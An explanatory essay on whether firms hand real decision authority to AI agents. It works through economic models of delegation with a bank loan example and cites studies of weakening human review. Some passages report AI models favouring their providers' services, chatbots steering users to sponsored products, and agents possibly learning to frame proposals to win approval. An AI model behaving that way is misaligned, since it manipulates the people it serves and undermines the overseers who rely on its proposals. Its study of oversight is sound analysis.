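# Will commercial incentives push firms to hand real decision authority to AI agents?

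## What does it mean for a firm to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegation, in the economics of organisations, means letting a subordinate decide something without asking first. Firms have always delegated decisions to employees, and for decades they have also delegated some to software, such as whether to accept a card payment or raise a customer's credit limit. More recently, companies have begun to deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that can plan and take actions through software tools as well as give advice. A company that deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone and which a person must approve. Economists have long studied the similar questions of when a boss gains by letting someone else decide and how an outsider could tell which of the two is deciding.

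Take a bank's loan desk. Software reads each application for a personal loan and recommends lending or refusing. The bank could run the desk in five ways:

- An advice desk, where a loan officer decides every application and consults the software when she likes.
- An approval desk, where the software proposes a decision on every application and nothing happens until the officer clicks "approve".
- A veto desk, where the software's decision takes effect after an hour unless the officer stops it.
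- An audit desk, where decisions take effect at once and an officer reads a sample of them each month.
- An unattended desk, where decisions take effect at once and nobody looks.

The software can be identical at all five. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same point about AI agents in general, treating how far a system acts without its user as a design decision separate from how capable the system is. The unattended desk already exists in practice. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million for using software to deactivate drivers' accounts without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

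The principal is the party on whose behalf somebody else decides, in this case the bank's owners or the senior manager who runs lending for them. The subordinate is the person or program that proposes or decides for the principal. (Economists call the subordinate the "agent", which is easily confused with "AI agent".) The loan officer is the bank's subordinate, but she also stands in for the bank when she deals with the software.

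*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Formal authority is "the right to decide", which includes the right to overrule a subordinate. Real authority is "the effective control over decisions". In this account, a principal can have formal authority without real authority because she knows too little about the options. She can always reject a proposal, but whatever she picks instead may well be worse, so she does best to approve it as long as the subordinate's aims are not too far from hers. Approving a proposal without the information needed to judge it is rubber-stamping. In this theory it is sensible for an uninformed boss, though the word suggests laziness. Aghion and Tirole find it at every level of the corporate hierarchy, where shareholders barely control the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives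 rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

### A signature without control, and control without a signature

A loan officer who uses software to help her approve loans has formal authority over every loan. She also has real authority if she has the applicant's file, time to read it, and some idea of when the software goes wrong. If she lacks these, the software has the real authority, even though her name is still on each decision.

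SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay, but it does not grant or refuse loans itself. One applicant's dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A bank employee had made the final refusal, according to the legal note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, so formally a human had decided. But the German court that referred the case reported that a poor score led "in almost all cases" to refusal. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, explains that the European court relied on that description to treat the score itself as the decision. The European court was therefore considering real authority rather than formal authority, though "almost all cases" is the German court's description of how banks behave, not a measured rate.

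People and software can also each make some of the decisions within a single process. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* records that most of them regarded their tools as decision support because a hiring manager made the selection. In the regulator's own illustration, a manager sees candidates marked green, amber or red and has been trained to review them all. She studies the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager decides on the greens, but in the regulator's view the software decides on the reds, even though she clicks the button in both cases. Whether a human decides may therefore have no single answer for a whole system, so the question has to be asked about each kind of decision the system touches.

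Managers can lose control even earlier, before there is anything to approve. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a credit officer. Her signature identifies who was accountable for the loan, but the system has already ranked and filtered what she sees.

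A machine can also act with no person present and still carry out a person's decision. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making), gives the example of a business that chooses in advance which payment cards it accepts. The software then accepts or rejects each card, but the person who drew up the list made the decision. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) extends this idea to larger decisions. An executive who approved the objectives, thresholds and permissions of an automated process may have exercised her authority well before the first case came in.

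That extension holds completely for the card list, since anyone who has read the list can predict every outcome. It holds only partly for a credit model. The executive who sets the model's cut-off score controls roughly how many loans the bank makes and how much risk it carries, but she neither controls nor knows in advance whether a particular applicant will get a loan. It seems right to say that she has real authority over the lending policy and the model has it over the individual loan. The ICO draws a similar line, since it does not count designing a system as meaningful human involvement in the decisions the system later makes about people. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) puts more weight on the policy level. It treats an AI agent as having no ambitions of its own, so that power passes to whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. That is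 plausible where those settings determine what the agent will do. The looser they are, the more of the decision is left to the agent rather than to whoever configured it.

### Delegation as a promise

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can give formal authority away through a contract that grants an employee an irrevocable right to make a certain decision. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy, in "Informal Authority in Organizations" (1999), doubted that this happens inside firms. They argued that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision and the subordinate cannot enforce a right to decide, so formal authority stays with the boss. Delegation, on their account, is her promise not to use that authority, and she keeps the promise only while she would lose more in trust and future cooperation by breaking it than she would gain by overruling the subordinate. A firm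 can transfer a decision permanently only by selling the unit that makes it.

Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior may know she would have chosen differently and still let a minor matter pass, to protect a reputation for not meddling. This looks the same from outside as rubber-stamping, but she has judged the proposal and decided not to overrule it, while an uninformed boss approves it without judging it.

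A firm's promise not to overrule a subordinate binds it less when the subordinate is software. A loan officer whose manager keeps reversing her will stop putting effort into her files, which gives the manager a reason to hold back. A scoring model works the same way however often it is overruled, and the bank can switch it off without breaking a promise to it. So a firm that gives a machine authority gives up very little on paper. It can write a mandate, which states what the system may decide and within what limits, and withdraw it the next day.

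A firm may still find it hard in practice to withdraw a machine's authority. Suppose the bank replaced an approval desk of forty officers with an unattended one and let thirty-eight of them go. It could still switch the system off, but applications would pile up, customers who expect an answer in minutes would go elsewhere, and the two remaining officers may not have judged a loan from scratch in years. The bank would also be bound by its promises to other people, such as borrowers with signed agreements. Those promises, and the people who could take the work back, are a better guide to how revocable a machine's authority is than the off switch.

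Aghion and Tirole call the middle ground contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the principal can later reverse the act at a cost. In their example, the stakes of a decision can be small or large, and the cost of reversal lies between the two. The principal overrules the subordinate when the stakes turn out to be large and lets the decision stand when they are small, even though she knows by then that another choice would have been better.

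Suppose that unwinding a loan after the money has gone out costs the bank £400 in staff time and legal work. A manager will unwind a loan that would lose the bank £3,000 but leave one that would lose £150, so the software's decision is final for any loan that would lose less than £400. The veto desk and the audit desk are both forms of contingent delegation, and they differ mainly in the cost of reversal. Reversing a decision costs almost nothing during the veto hour, but by the monthly audit the borrower has spent the money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly separates tasks a firm might give an AI agent into those that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, and those that are not, such as sending the email, deleting the database or executing a trade.

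### How to tell who really decides

An organisation chart doesn't show who has real authority, so observers have to infer it. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which a person replaces the system's recommendation or action with their own decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates.

A low override rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking a system's decisions, because the system may be right. If loan software makes 2 mistakes in every 1,000 applications, an officer who reads every file carefully will override it about twice per 1,000, while one who accepts every decision without reading the file will never override it. Someone counting only overrides would need roughly 2,000 cases to tell the two officers apart with any confidence.

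The number of overrides becomes informative when compared with the system's error rate. Suppose the software gets 30 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, meaning a competent officer with the full file would have decided differently. If the officer overrides 5, at least 25 mistakes went through. If she overrides 30, she may have caught all the mistakes, or she may have overturned 30 sound decisions and missed every mistake. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not evidence of good oversight either, and calls for examining the reasons behind rejections and reading individual cases alongside the numbers. The error rate is also hard to measure in lending, since a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

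A boss with a great deal of control may hardly ever overrule anyone. Aghion and Tirole note that one must correct for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that the boss will reject his favourite project does not propose it. Something similar happens with software if the bank retrains its model on the officers' past corrections. The model's proposals come to resemble what the officers would have chosen, so overrides become rare because the officers' judgement shaped the model.

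Other signs help to separate these cases, and the easiest to check is how much time the officer has for each decision. An officer who must clear 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a missing signature but probably not to judge whether a self-employed applicant's income is stable.

The reviewer also needs information that does not pass through the system. California's privacy rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), count human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An officer who sees only a summary written by the software can check that it supports the recommendation, but cannot tell if it left out a bankruptcy. A second score from another vendor may not help much, since different systems can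 draw on the same data.

The power to refuse matters only if the officer can use it without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks that overriding carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". The bank penalizes disagreement if it ranks its officers by files cleared per day, or makes them justify overrides in writing but not approvals. The time or money needed to reverse a decision also matters, because it affects how large a mistake must be before someone bothers to correct it.

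Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people try to influence, a test that deserves more use. At a lender with a scoring model, the loan officer probably makes the decisions if mortgage brokers take her to lunch, while the model probably makes them if brokers spend their time learning how to word applications to score well.

### AI agents and the older systems

The loan software described so far is of an older kind. It takes in a fixed set of facts and returns a score or a yes or no, so the loan officer has one output to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, contrast this with AI agents, which carry out many steps and produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. An AI agent handling a loan might write to the applicant for payslips, query the credit bureau, decide that a gap in employment needs no explanation,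 choose an interest rate and send the offer. Each step limits the ones that follow. An officer who approves only the final offer never sees the agent's decision about the employment gap, which may have determined the outcome.

The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Designers grade them by how much they leave to the user. Feng and colleagues name five roles for that user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scale resembles the five desks and has the same limitation, because it describes only how much involvement the designer intended. At the lowest level, the AI agent takes no action without the user's approval, but a user who approves everything without reading it still gives the agent real authority.

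Much of the evidence on delegation to machines comes from older systems, such as credit scores, hiring filters, pricing and trading algorithms, and software that schedules and dismisses workers. This evidence bears on AI agents because who has real authority depends mostly on the firm. How many files a loan officer must clear, how an override affects her bonus, and what it costs to undo a mistake do not depend on whether a scorecard or a language model produced the recommendation. Firms have also used the older systems long enough for researchers to study their effects on decisions over years.

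The evidence from older systems applies less well where the range of things the machine does matters. A credit score can only be too high or too low, and the bank can estimate how often that happens. An AI agent can go wrong at any step, sometimes in ways nobody listed beforehand, so its error rate is harder to establish and an override rate is harder to interpret. Findings from the older systems therefore probably overstate slightly how well a human reviewer would catch an agent's mistakes. On the other hand, if the agent is right more often than the old scorecard, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to miss.

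## Why can a firm keep the final say and still lose control?

A loan officer who may reject any proposal has the final say, but that right is useful to her only when she knows enough to prefer something else, and learning enough takes time. In Aghion and Tirole's small mathematical model of this problem, the boss chooses how much to learn about each decision. Applied to software, the model implies that a firm can lose control of its decisions simply because the software gets better, even if the firm keeps every right it had and nobody neglects their job.

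### The model

Suppose the bank also lends to small businesses. It can offer each applicant any of a dozen packages, which combine an amount, an interest rate and some security. One package would earn the bank the most, and a few would lose it a lot of money. Until somebody has studied the business, the bank can't tell which packages are which, so picking one at random is worse than refusing the loan, which earns nothing.

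The officer is the principal and the software is her subordinate. The model needs four quantities:

- B, the stake, is the bank's profit from its best package.
- E is the chance that the officer works out what each package is worth. She sets E by deciding how long to spend on the file, at a cost g(E) that climbs more and more steeply.
- e is the chance that the software works it out.
- α (alpha) is congruence, the share of B that the bank earns on average from the package the software prefers.

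A human subordinate's α is below 1 because he has interests of his own. He might favour a deal that is easy to administer or that will impress his next employer. Software has no career, but its α is also below 1 if its designers trained it on the wrong target, such as repayment in the first year instead of over the whole loan.

The officer and the software study the application at the same time. If she works out the packages, she picks the best one and the bank earns B, whatever the software proposed. If only the software has worked them out, it proposes its favourite and she approves, because αB beats nothing. If neither has, the bank refuses. The bank can therefore expect

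EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The software has real authority when it has an answer and the officer doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

The officer still has to decide how hard to look. When she is informed the bank gets B, and when she isn't it gets eαB on average. She should go on checking until the difference no longer covers the cost of a little more checking, written g′(E):

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

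The left-hand side is the bank's average loss from relying on the software. Better software reduces this loss, so the officer checks less.

### What better software does to control

Let B = 1 and let checking cost E²/2, so that the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. A human subordinate's e would fall as the officer checked more, but software's doesn't, so e can stay fixed. Here are two systems, one mediocre and one good:

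| | Mediocre software | Good software |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence, α | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Software works out the packages, e | 50% | 95% |
| Officer works out the packages, E | 60% | about 10% |
| Software's proposal prevails | 20% | about 86% |
| Neither does, and the bank refuses | 20% | about 4.5% |
| Bank's payoff after the cost of checking | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The officer keeps formal authority in both columns because they can reject any package, but in the right-hand column the software has real authority over about six loans in seven.

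She is also right to check less. If she kept investigating 60% of the applications after the good software arrived, she would spend 0.18 on checking to find improvements worth about 0.06, and the bank's payoff would drop from 0.91 to 0.78. More than half of the bank's gain from the better system comes from the time the officer saves.

The bank still makes wrong loans. In a special case from the paper, only two packages are worth considering. One earns B, the other earns nothing, and α is the chance that the software prefers the right one. The bank ends up with the wrong package in 4.0% of applications under the mediocre software and 4.3% under the good one. The good software prefers the wrong package only a quarter as often, but it makes a proposal nearly twice as often, and the officer is much less likely to catch a bad one. Her overrides fall from 6% of applications to about half a percent,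 but this drop doesn't mean that fewer bad loans are getting through.

These results depend on the size of the stake. If the stake B were five times as large and the cost curve stayed the same, the officer would check the good software about half the time, so firms will probably lose control of small decisions long before large ones. The officer also needs to know α and e to choose a sensible rate of checking, and she learns them by checking. If the software gets worse after she has cut back, she may take a long time to notice.

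### Overload, urgency and too many bosses

A boss may also check each subordinate less because she has more of them to watch, even if the software is no better. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior with m subordinates, for whom the burden of checking depends on her total effort across all of them. In the example above, her chance of being informed about any one subordinate's project falls to (1 − αe)/m. With the same total effort, an officer watching ten mediocre systems instead of one would be informed about 6% of each system's cases instead of 60%, and the systems' proposals would prevail 47% of the time instead of 20%.

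Wages limit how many people a firm puts under one manager. Gallup finds a median of about five to six employees per manager, with only 13% of managers overseeing 25 or more. AI agents cost much less to add. If e is fixed, Aghion and Tirole's equations imply that a firm should add another agent as long as its unchecked proposals are worth more than it costs to run (eαB is greater than the running cost). The manager's attention doesn't affect this rule, because she does the same total amount of checking and spreads it over more agents. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, the cruise line Virgin Voyages went from 50 AI agents to more than 1,500 in four months, although that count is for the whole company, not for each supervisor.

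Software companies are a good test because their engineers traditionally review each other's code changes before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the volume of changes had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This is close to what the model implies when m rises.

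Reviewers seem to have lost control more because of the volume of changes than because they came to trust AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The company didn't let automated review approve any changes until late in the period, and by then people had already lost much of their real authority. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though reversals would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain.

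Reviewers elsewhere report the same problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Among those who could compare their reviews with those before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said less often. Changes have also become harder to check, as 49% said that authors more often cannot explain their own code and 26% said less often. One reviewer used to go easy on colleagues with a good record, but now feels that every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's work. In the model's terms, he is less sure of α and wants to check more, but the queue leaves him less time to do so.

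Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose an online retailer's AI agent proposes a special offer that will earn money only until rivals copy it. The manager can hold it back while she looks for a better one, but each minute of delay costs a minute's profit. Say she has a 10% chance per minute of finding the best offer, and the agent's offer earns 80% as much as the best. Under Aghion and Tirole's condition, she should launch the agent's offer without looking at it if rivals will respond within 40 minutes. If the agent's offer earns 95% as much, the cutoff rises to 190 minutes. So the better the agent, the less urgent a decision needs to be for the manager to approve the agent's proposal without reviewing it.

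AI agents make more decisions urgent in this sense, because work piles up behind whoever has to approve it. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) notes that AI agents can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. Some of the pressure to hurry comes from coworkers rather than the market. In interviews by Newman and colleagues, one developer said of people waiting on reviews that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

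Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose two managers share responsibility for the mediocre loan software, and each gets half the benefit of a good decision. Each has less reason to check and can hope that the other will. With the same cost curve, each is informed 23% of the time and at least one of them 41% of the time, compared with 60% for a single officer. The result can reverse if the cost of checking rises very steeply for each person, since two people can then check more than one could. It can also change if the managers want different things, since a compliance department that distrusts the sales department has a reason to read the file itself. But if three departments approve an AI agent because each assumes the others have looked at it, the agent may get less scrutiny than one with a single owner.

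In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior protects a reputation for not meddling. With AI agents, that reputation should matter only through its effect on the people who run them. If a manager keeps reversing the decisions of the pricing team's agent, the team will see this as reversing its own decisions.

Good measurement of results matters more. The paper cites General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure. Firms will probably treat AI agents the same way, and check least often on those whose results can be measured by a number that managers trust.

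### Why keep the right to decide at all?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss gives up formal authority to get subordinates to show more initiative or to accept the job. Subordinates whom nobody can overrule gain more from studying the options. People also value deciding things that affect them, so an employer who lets them decide can pay them less. Neither reason seems to apply to software, which doesn't need to be motivated or persuaded to take the job. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people and don't make this claim themselves, but their model suggests that a profit-seeking firm should keep formal authority over its software and let the software have real authority.

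If the bank gave the software an irrevocable right to choose, the officer's knowledge would count only when the software had no answer. For any given amount of checking, keeping the right to overrule earns the bank Ee(1 − α)B more than giving it away. This is the chance that both the officer and the software are informed, multiplied by what the bank loses when the software's choice stands. It can't be negative, but it can become very small. On a loan where B is £1,000, if the officer adjusts her checking to suit each arrangement, the right to overrule is worth £55 with the mediocre software and £3.50 with the good one.

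Managers may also want the right for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned the model into a laboratory game in which one player could let another choose the project. Players broadly responded to changes in the payoffs as the theory predicts, but they handed over authority in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected earnings. They seem to have disliked being overruled, since those who had just been overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round. People show some of the same reluctance towards machines. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared forms of AI help in a negotiation. People who preferred an AI that advised them to one that bargained for them gave reasons such as "I still have full control".

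The laboratory evidence also suggests that real authority may move less than the inference implies. Players who held the right to decide put more effort into investigating than would have maximised their earnings, and they didn't learn to cut back. A loan officer might be similarly conscientious, but she would have a queue of files, while the players considered one project at a time.

A bigger difficulty is that the people who work with the software still need motivation. A good loan officer visits the shop, notices that it is empty on a Saturday, and puts that in the file. If her signature is a formality, she has little reason to go. In the game, between 30% and 50% of the players without authority made no effort, although a little effort would almost always have earned them more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by Athey, Bryan and Gans in which a firm may keep a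 human in charge for this reason even when the AI predicts better. Such a firm has to leave its officers some real authority, because they will soon notice if their authority is only formal.

Speed creates a different problem for the inference. The £3.50 is also the most the bank should pay to keep the right to overrule the good software. If prior approval costs more than that in officers' time and lost customers, the bank should drop it. It can do so without making the software's decisions irrevocable by using contingent delegation, as the veto and audit desks do. So the inference has to be narrower. Firms have little reason to give software a right they cannot take back, but they have reason to give up prior approval openly wherever waiting costs more than the approval is worth.

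### The vendor behind the software

A vendor's interests can already affect what its AI product proposes, even though the software itself may have none. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, but expect this to change as agents come to act for many different people and organisations. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave AI models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or messaging, which several companies sell in comparable form. Of ten models with ties to one of these companies, six chose that company's services significantly more often than independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and built whole programs, the gap reached 39.2 points. In up to 90% of cases, an early choice of the company's service also carried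 over into later, unrelated parts of the program.

This lowers the customer's α, and the customer may not know it. A manager who approves the finished program without asking why it uses a particular storage service has let the model make a purchasing decision. A firm that names its preferred supplier in advance takes that choice away from the model. The comparison can't show whether any vendor intended the bias.

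Vendors also fix some of a system's priorities during training. *Behavioural feasible set* tested this with business dilemmas, such as whether to halt a food production line when contamination is legal but rising. An open model without the training that vendors use to instil safety and honesty favoured the cautious option, but changed its recommendation in 67% of tests when the prompt mentioned a crisis, a rival or impatient shareholders. The trained version of the same model did so in 9% of tests, and small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 25% and 2%. Many owners would welcome that consistency, but a manager who relies on such a system starts from priorities that the vendor chose. The prompts described pressure without stating a company policy, so a firm that wrote its policy into the instructions might get a different answer.

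A vendor, unlike its software, can also accept less money in return for influence, which brings back the participation motive in another form. It might charge less for a product that steers customers towards its partners. In a mild consumer version of this, ChatGPT may show advertisements below its answers to people on its free and Go plans, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). These are labelled and separate from the answer, so they fall far short of a right to decide for the user.

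### Choosing from somebody else's list

So far the officer has either known what every package is worth or known nothing. In practice she may know a great deal about the options she is shown and nothing about the rest. Suppose the bank's best package would earn £1,000, but the software shortlists three others, worth £800, £600 and £300. The officer studies all three, compares them correctly and picks the one worth £800. She may well have rejected the software's own favourite, but the bank still earns £200 less than it could have, because the shortlist left out the best package. The model already allows for this, since a subordinate without formal authority chooses which of his findings to pass on.

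The way options are described can affect what people choose, even when the whole list is available. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. When they used a chatbot that listed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2%. Everyone made their own choice, but only 22% of the persuasion group reported noticing any bias.

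The participants were consumers choosing a book, and the chatbot was instructed to sell. A credit officer has more at stake and more experience, so she should be harder to steer. The result on warnings carries over best. Telling people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books, lowered the figure only to 55.5%, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. A person can learn from such a warning that α is below 1, but not which option is better.

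Asking for the information in another form seems to work better. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user removed the tilt towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. The test measured what the models recommended, not what people then chose. Still, it suggests that a bank could recover some control with little effort by dictating how the software must present its proposals, for example by showing every package on the same page with the same types of figures for each.

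A table can compare options only on what the system has asked about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks customers mainly about the feature on which a favoured product does well. The customers answer truthfully and the assistant recommends the product that best fits their answers, but they end up with something worse than they could have had. The paper demonstrates this in a synthetic test, without real shoppers. Loan software could go wrong in the same way if it asked each business about its property and never about its slow months. The officer would then get an accurate table that favoured loans secured on buildings but didn't show that a seasonal business would struggle to make the payments in February.

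## When does a firm gain by letting the machine have the final say?

A boss who keeps the final say has to rely on what her subordinate tells her, and a subordinate who wants a different outcome has a reason to distort it. If she lets him decide, he will use everything he knows, but partly for his own ends. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared these two problems and found that a boss should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty about the right decision.

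Suppose a branch manager knows which credit limit for each customer is best for the bank. The bank's head of lending knows only that it lies between £0 and £10,000, with every figure equally likely. The manager earns a bonus on volume, so he always wants a limit £1,000 higher than the best one. The bank's loss grows with the square of the error. The manager's bias is 0.1 on a scale where £10,000 equals 1.

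If the manager sets the limits, every one is £1,000 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010 per customer.

If the head of lending asks the manager and then decides herself, she can't rely on his figure. If she subtracted £1,000 from whatever he said, he would add £1,000 to compensate. He can credibly tell her only whether the right limit is above or below £3,000, and she then sets the limit at the middle of that range, £6,500 or £1,500. For a customer who should get exactly £3,000, the manager would like £4,000, which is halfway between her two choices, so he gains nothing by lying. Her loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is three times the loss from delegating. If she ignored him and gave everyone £5,000, she would lose about 0.083.

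Delegating is better until the manager's bias reaches about £2,900. Whether she should delegate also depends on how much she knows. If she could already place the right limit within a range £3,000 wide, picking the middle would give her a loss of 0.0075, and she should decide for herself.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A manager who fears a veto proposes what the boss will approve, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows.

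This argument applies to software only if its output is exaggerated to influence the decision. A scoring model that runs £1,000 too high will do so whether or not anyone corrects for it. Once the head of lending notices this, she can subtract £1,000 from every figure and lose nothing, so she has no reason to give up the final say. The argument does apply if training has rewarded an AI agent for getting its proposals approved, since it may have learned to describe them in whatever way wins approval. It also applies if the people who configure the software have a bonus that depends on the result.

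### The officer who stops looking

Dessein's branch manager already knows the answer, but a loan officer usually has to find it out, and she may not bother if a machine will decide anyway. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem by changing Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI investigates instead of the boss.

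The bank can give the final say to either the officer or the AI, with the other as a fallback when the first has no answer. As before, each applicant could get one of several loan packages, and nobody can tell the packages apart at first.

- The AI works out the packages with probability E, at no extra cost, and picks the one that is best for the bank. That package earns the bank B and is worth βb to the officer.
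- The officer works them out with probability e. Her effort costs her g(e). She picks her own favourite, which is worth b to her and earns the bank αB.

So α is now the officer's congruence with the bank, and the AI's congruence is perfect. If the officer has the final say, the payoffs are:

Bank: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Officer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has the final say, they are:

Bank: EB + (1 − E)eαB

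Officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The officer keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort outweighs its benefit to her. If she has the final say, she stops where (1 − βE)b = g′(e). If the AI has it, she stops where (1 − E)b = g′(e), because what she learns counts only when the AI has no answer. Since β is at most 1, she never works harder when the AI has the final say than when she does. Athey and colleagues warn that the human may "fall asleep at the wheel". A better AI reduces her effort under both arrangements.

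Now let b = B = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and suppose effort e lowers the officer's payoff by e²/2. She then chooses effort 1 − 0.5E if she has the final say and 1 − E if the AI has it. The bank's payoff is therefore 0.9 − 0.45E + 0.5E² if she has the final say and 0.9 − 0.8E + 0.9E² if the AI has it.

| AI reliability, E | Officer's success rate, officer decides | Officer's success rate, AI decides | Bank's payoff, officer decides | Bank's payoff, AI decides |
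|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | – | 0.900 | – |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| 88% | 56% | 12% | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5% | 0.924 | 0.952 |

Giving the AI the final say earns the bank more than giving it to the officer when 0.4E is more than 0.35, or E is above 0.875. But a bank with no AI earns 0.9, and giving the AI the final say beats that only when 0.9E is more than 0.8, or E is above about 0.889. Giving the officer the final say, with the AI as a fallback, beats 0.9 only when E is above 0.9, and by then giving the AI the final say earns even more. This bank should therefore do without AI until the AI's reliability reaches about 89%, and then give it the final say immediately.

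Even a free AI assistant can make the bank poorer. Without one, this officer works out every application. With one that succeeds half the time, she stops working out a quarter of them, and the AI works out only half of those.

The paper's simplified rule for this cost curve gives the AI the final say if 1 ≥ αβ, which is always true because neither α nor β can exceed 1. But the rule doesn't follow from the payoffs. In the 50% row, for example, the bank does better with the officer in charge. The error comes from a ratio of the two effort levels, which the paper inverts.

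### How much depends on the assumptions

The straight jump from no AI to AI authority depends on b = 1, which makes the officer so motivated that she never fails on her own. If b is 0.8, she works out 80% of applications without help, and the AI can help with the rest. The bank should then use no AI while E is below 0.4, keep the officer in charge with an AI as backup from 0.4 to 0.875, and give the AI the final say above that. The middle arrangement looks more like what most people mean by a human working with AI.

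The shape of the cost curve matters less. If b is 1 again and the officer's effort responds half as strongly to what she has to gain, the bank still switches directly from no AI to AI authority, but at a reliability of about 0.845.

A more important assumption is that the bank gets the officer's effort for nothing. If it instead has to pay her a fixed salary that covers the effort she makes under each arrangement, then with b = 1 it earns 0.4 without AI, 0.4 + 0.05E + 0.375E² with the officer in charge, and 0.4 + 0.2E + 0.4E² with the AI in charge. AI authority is now best at any level of reliability. The case for keeping a person in charge therefore seems strongest where people care about the work and put in effort that the firm doesn't fully pay for.

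To keep her in charge, the bank must also keep a promise not to overrule her, of the kind Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described. When the AI is 80% reliable, she and the AI both have an answer for 48% of applications. In each of those cases, the bank could take a package worth 1 but has to let her choose one worth 0.9. If it starts overruling her, she will expect it to continue, and her success rate will fall from 60% towards 20%.

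Athey and colleagues use the model to distinguish four kinds of AI that a firm might want:

- Replacement AI has the final say, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible.
- Augmentation AI supports a person who has the final say and whose effort hardly falls as the AI improves, so the firm again wants a better one.
- Unreliable AI has the final say, but the firm prefers it to be worse than it could be, so that people stay alert for the cases it can't handle.
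- Antagonistic AI stands behind a person who has the final say, and the firm wants its choices to be ones she dislikes, so that she works to avoid them.

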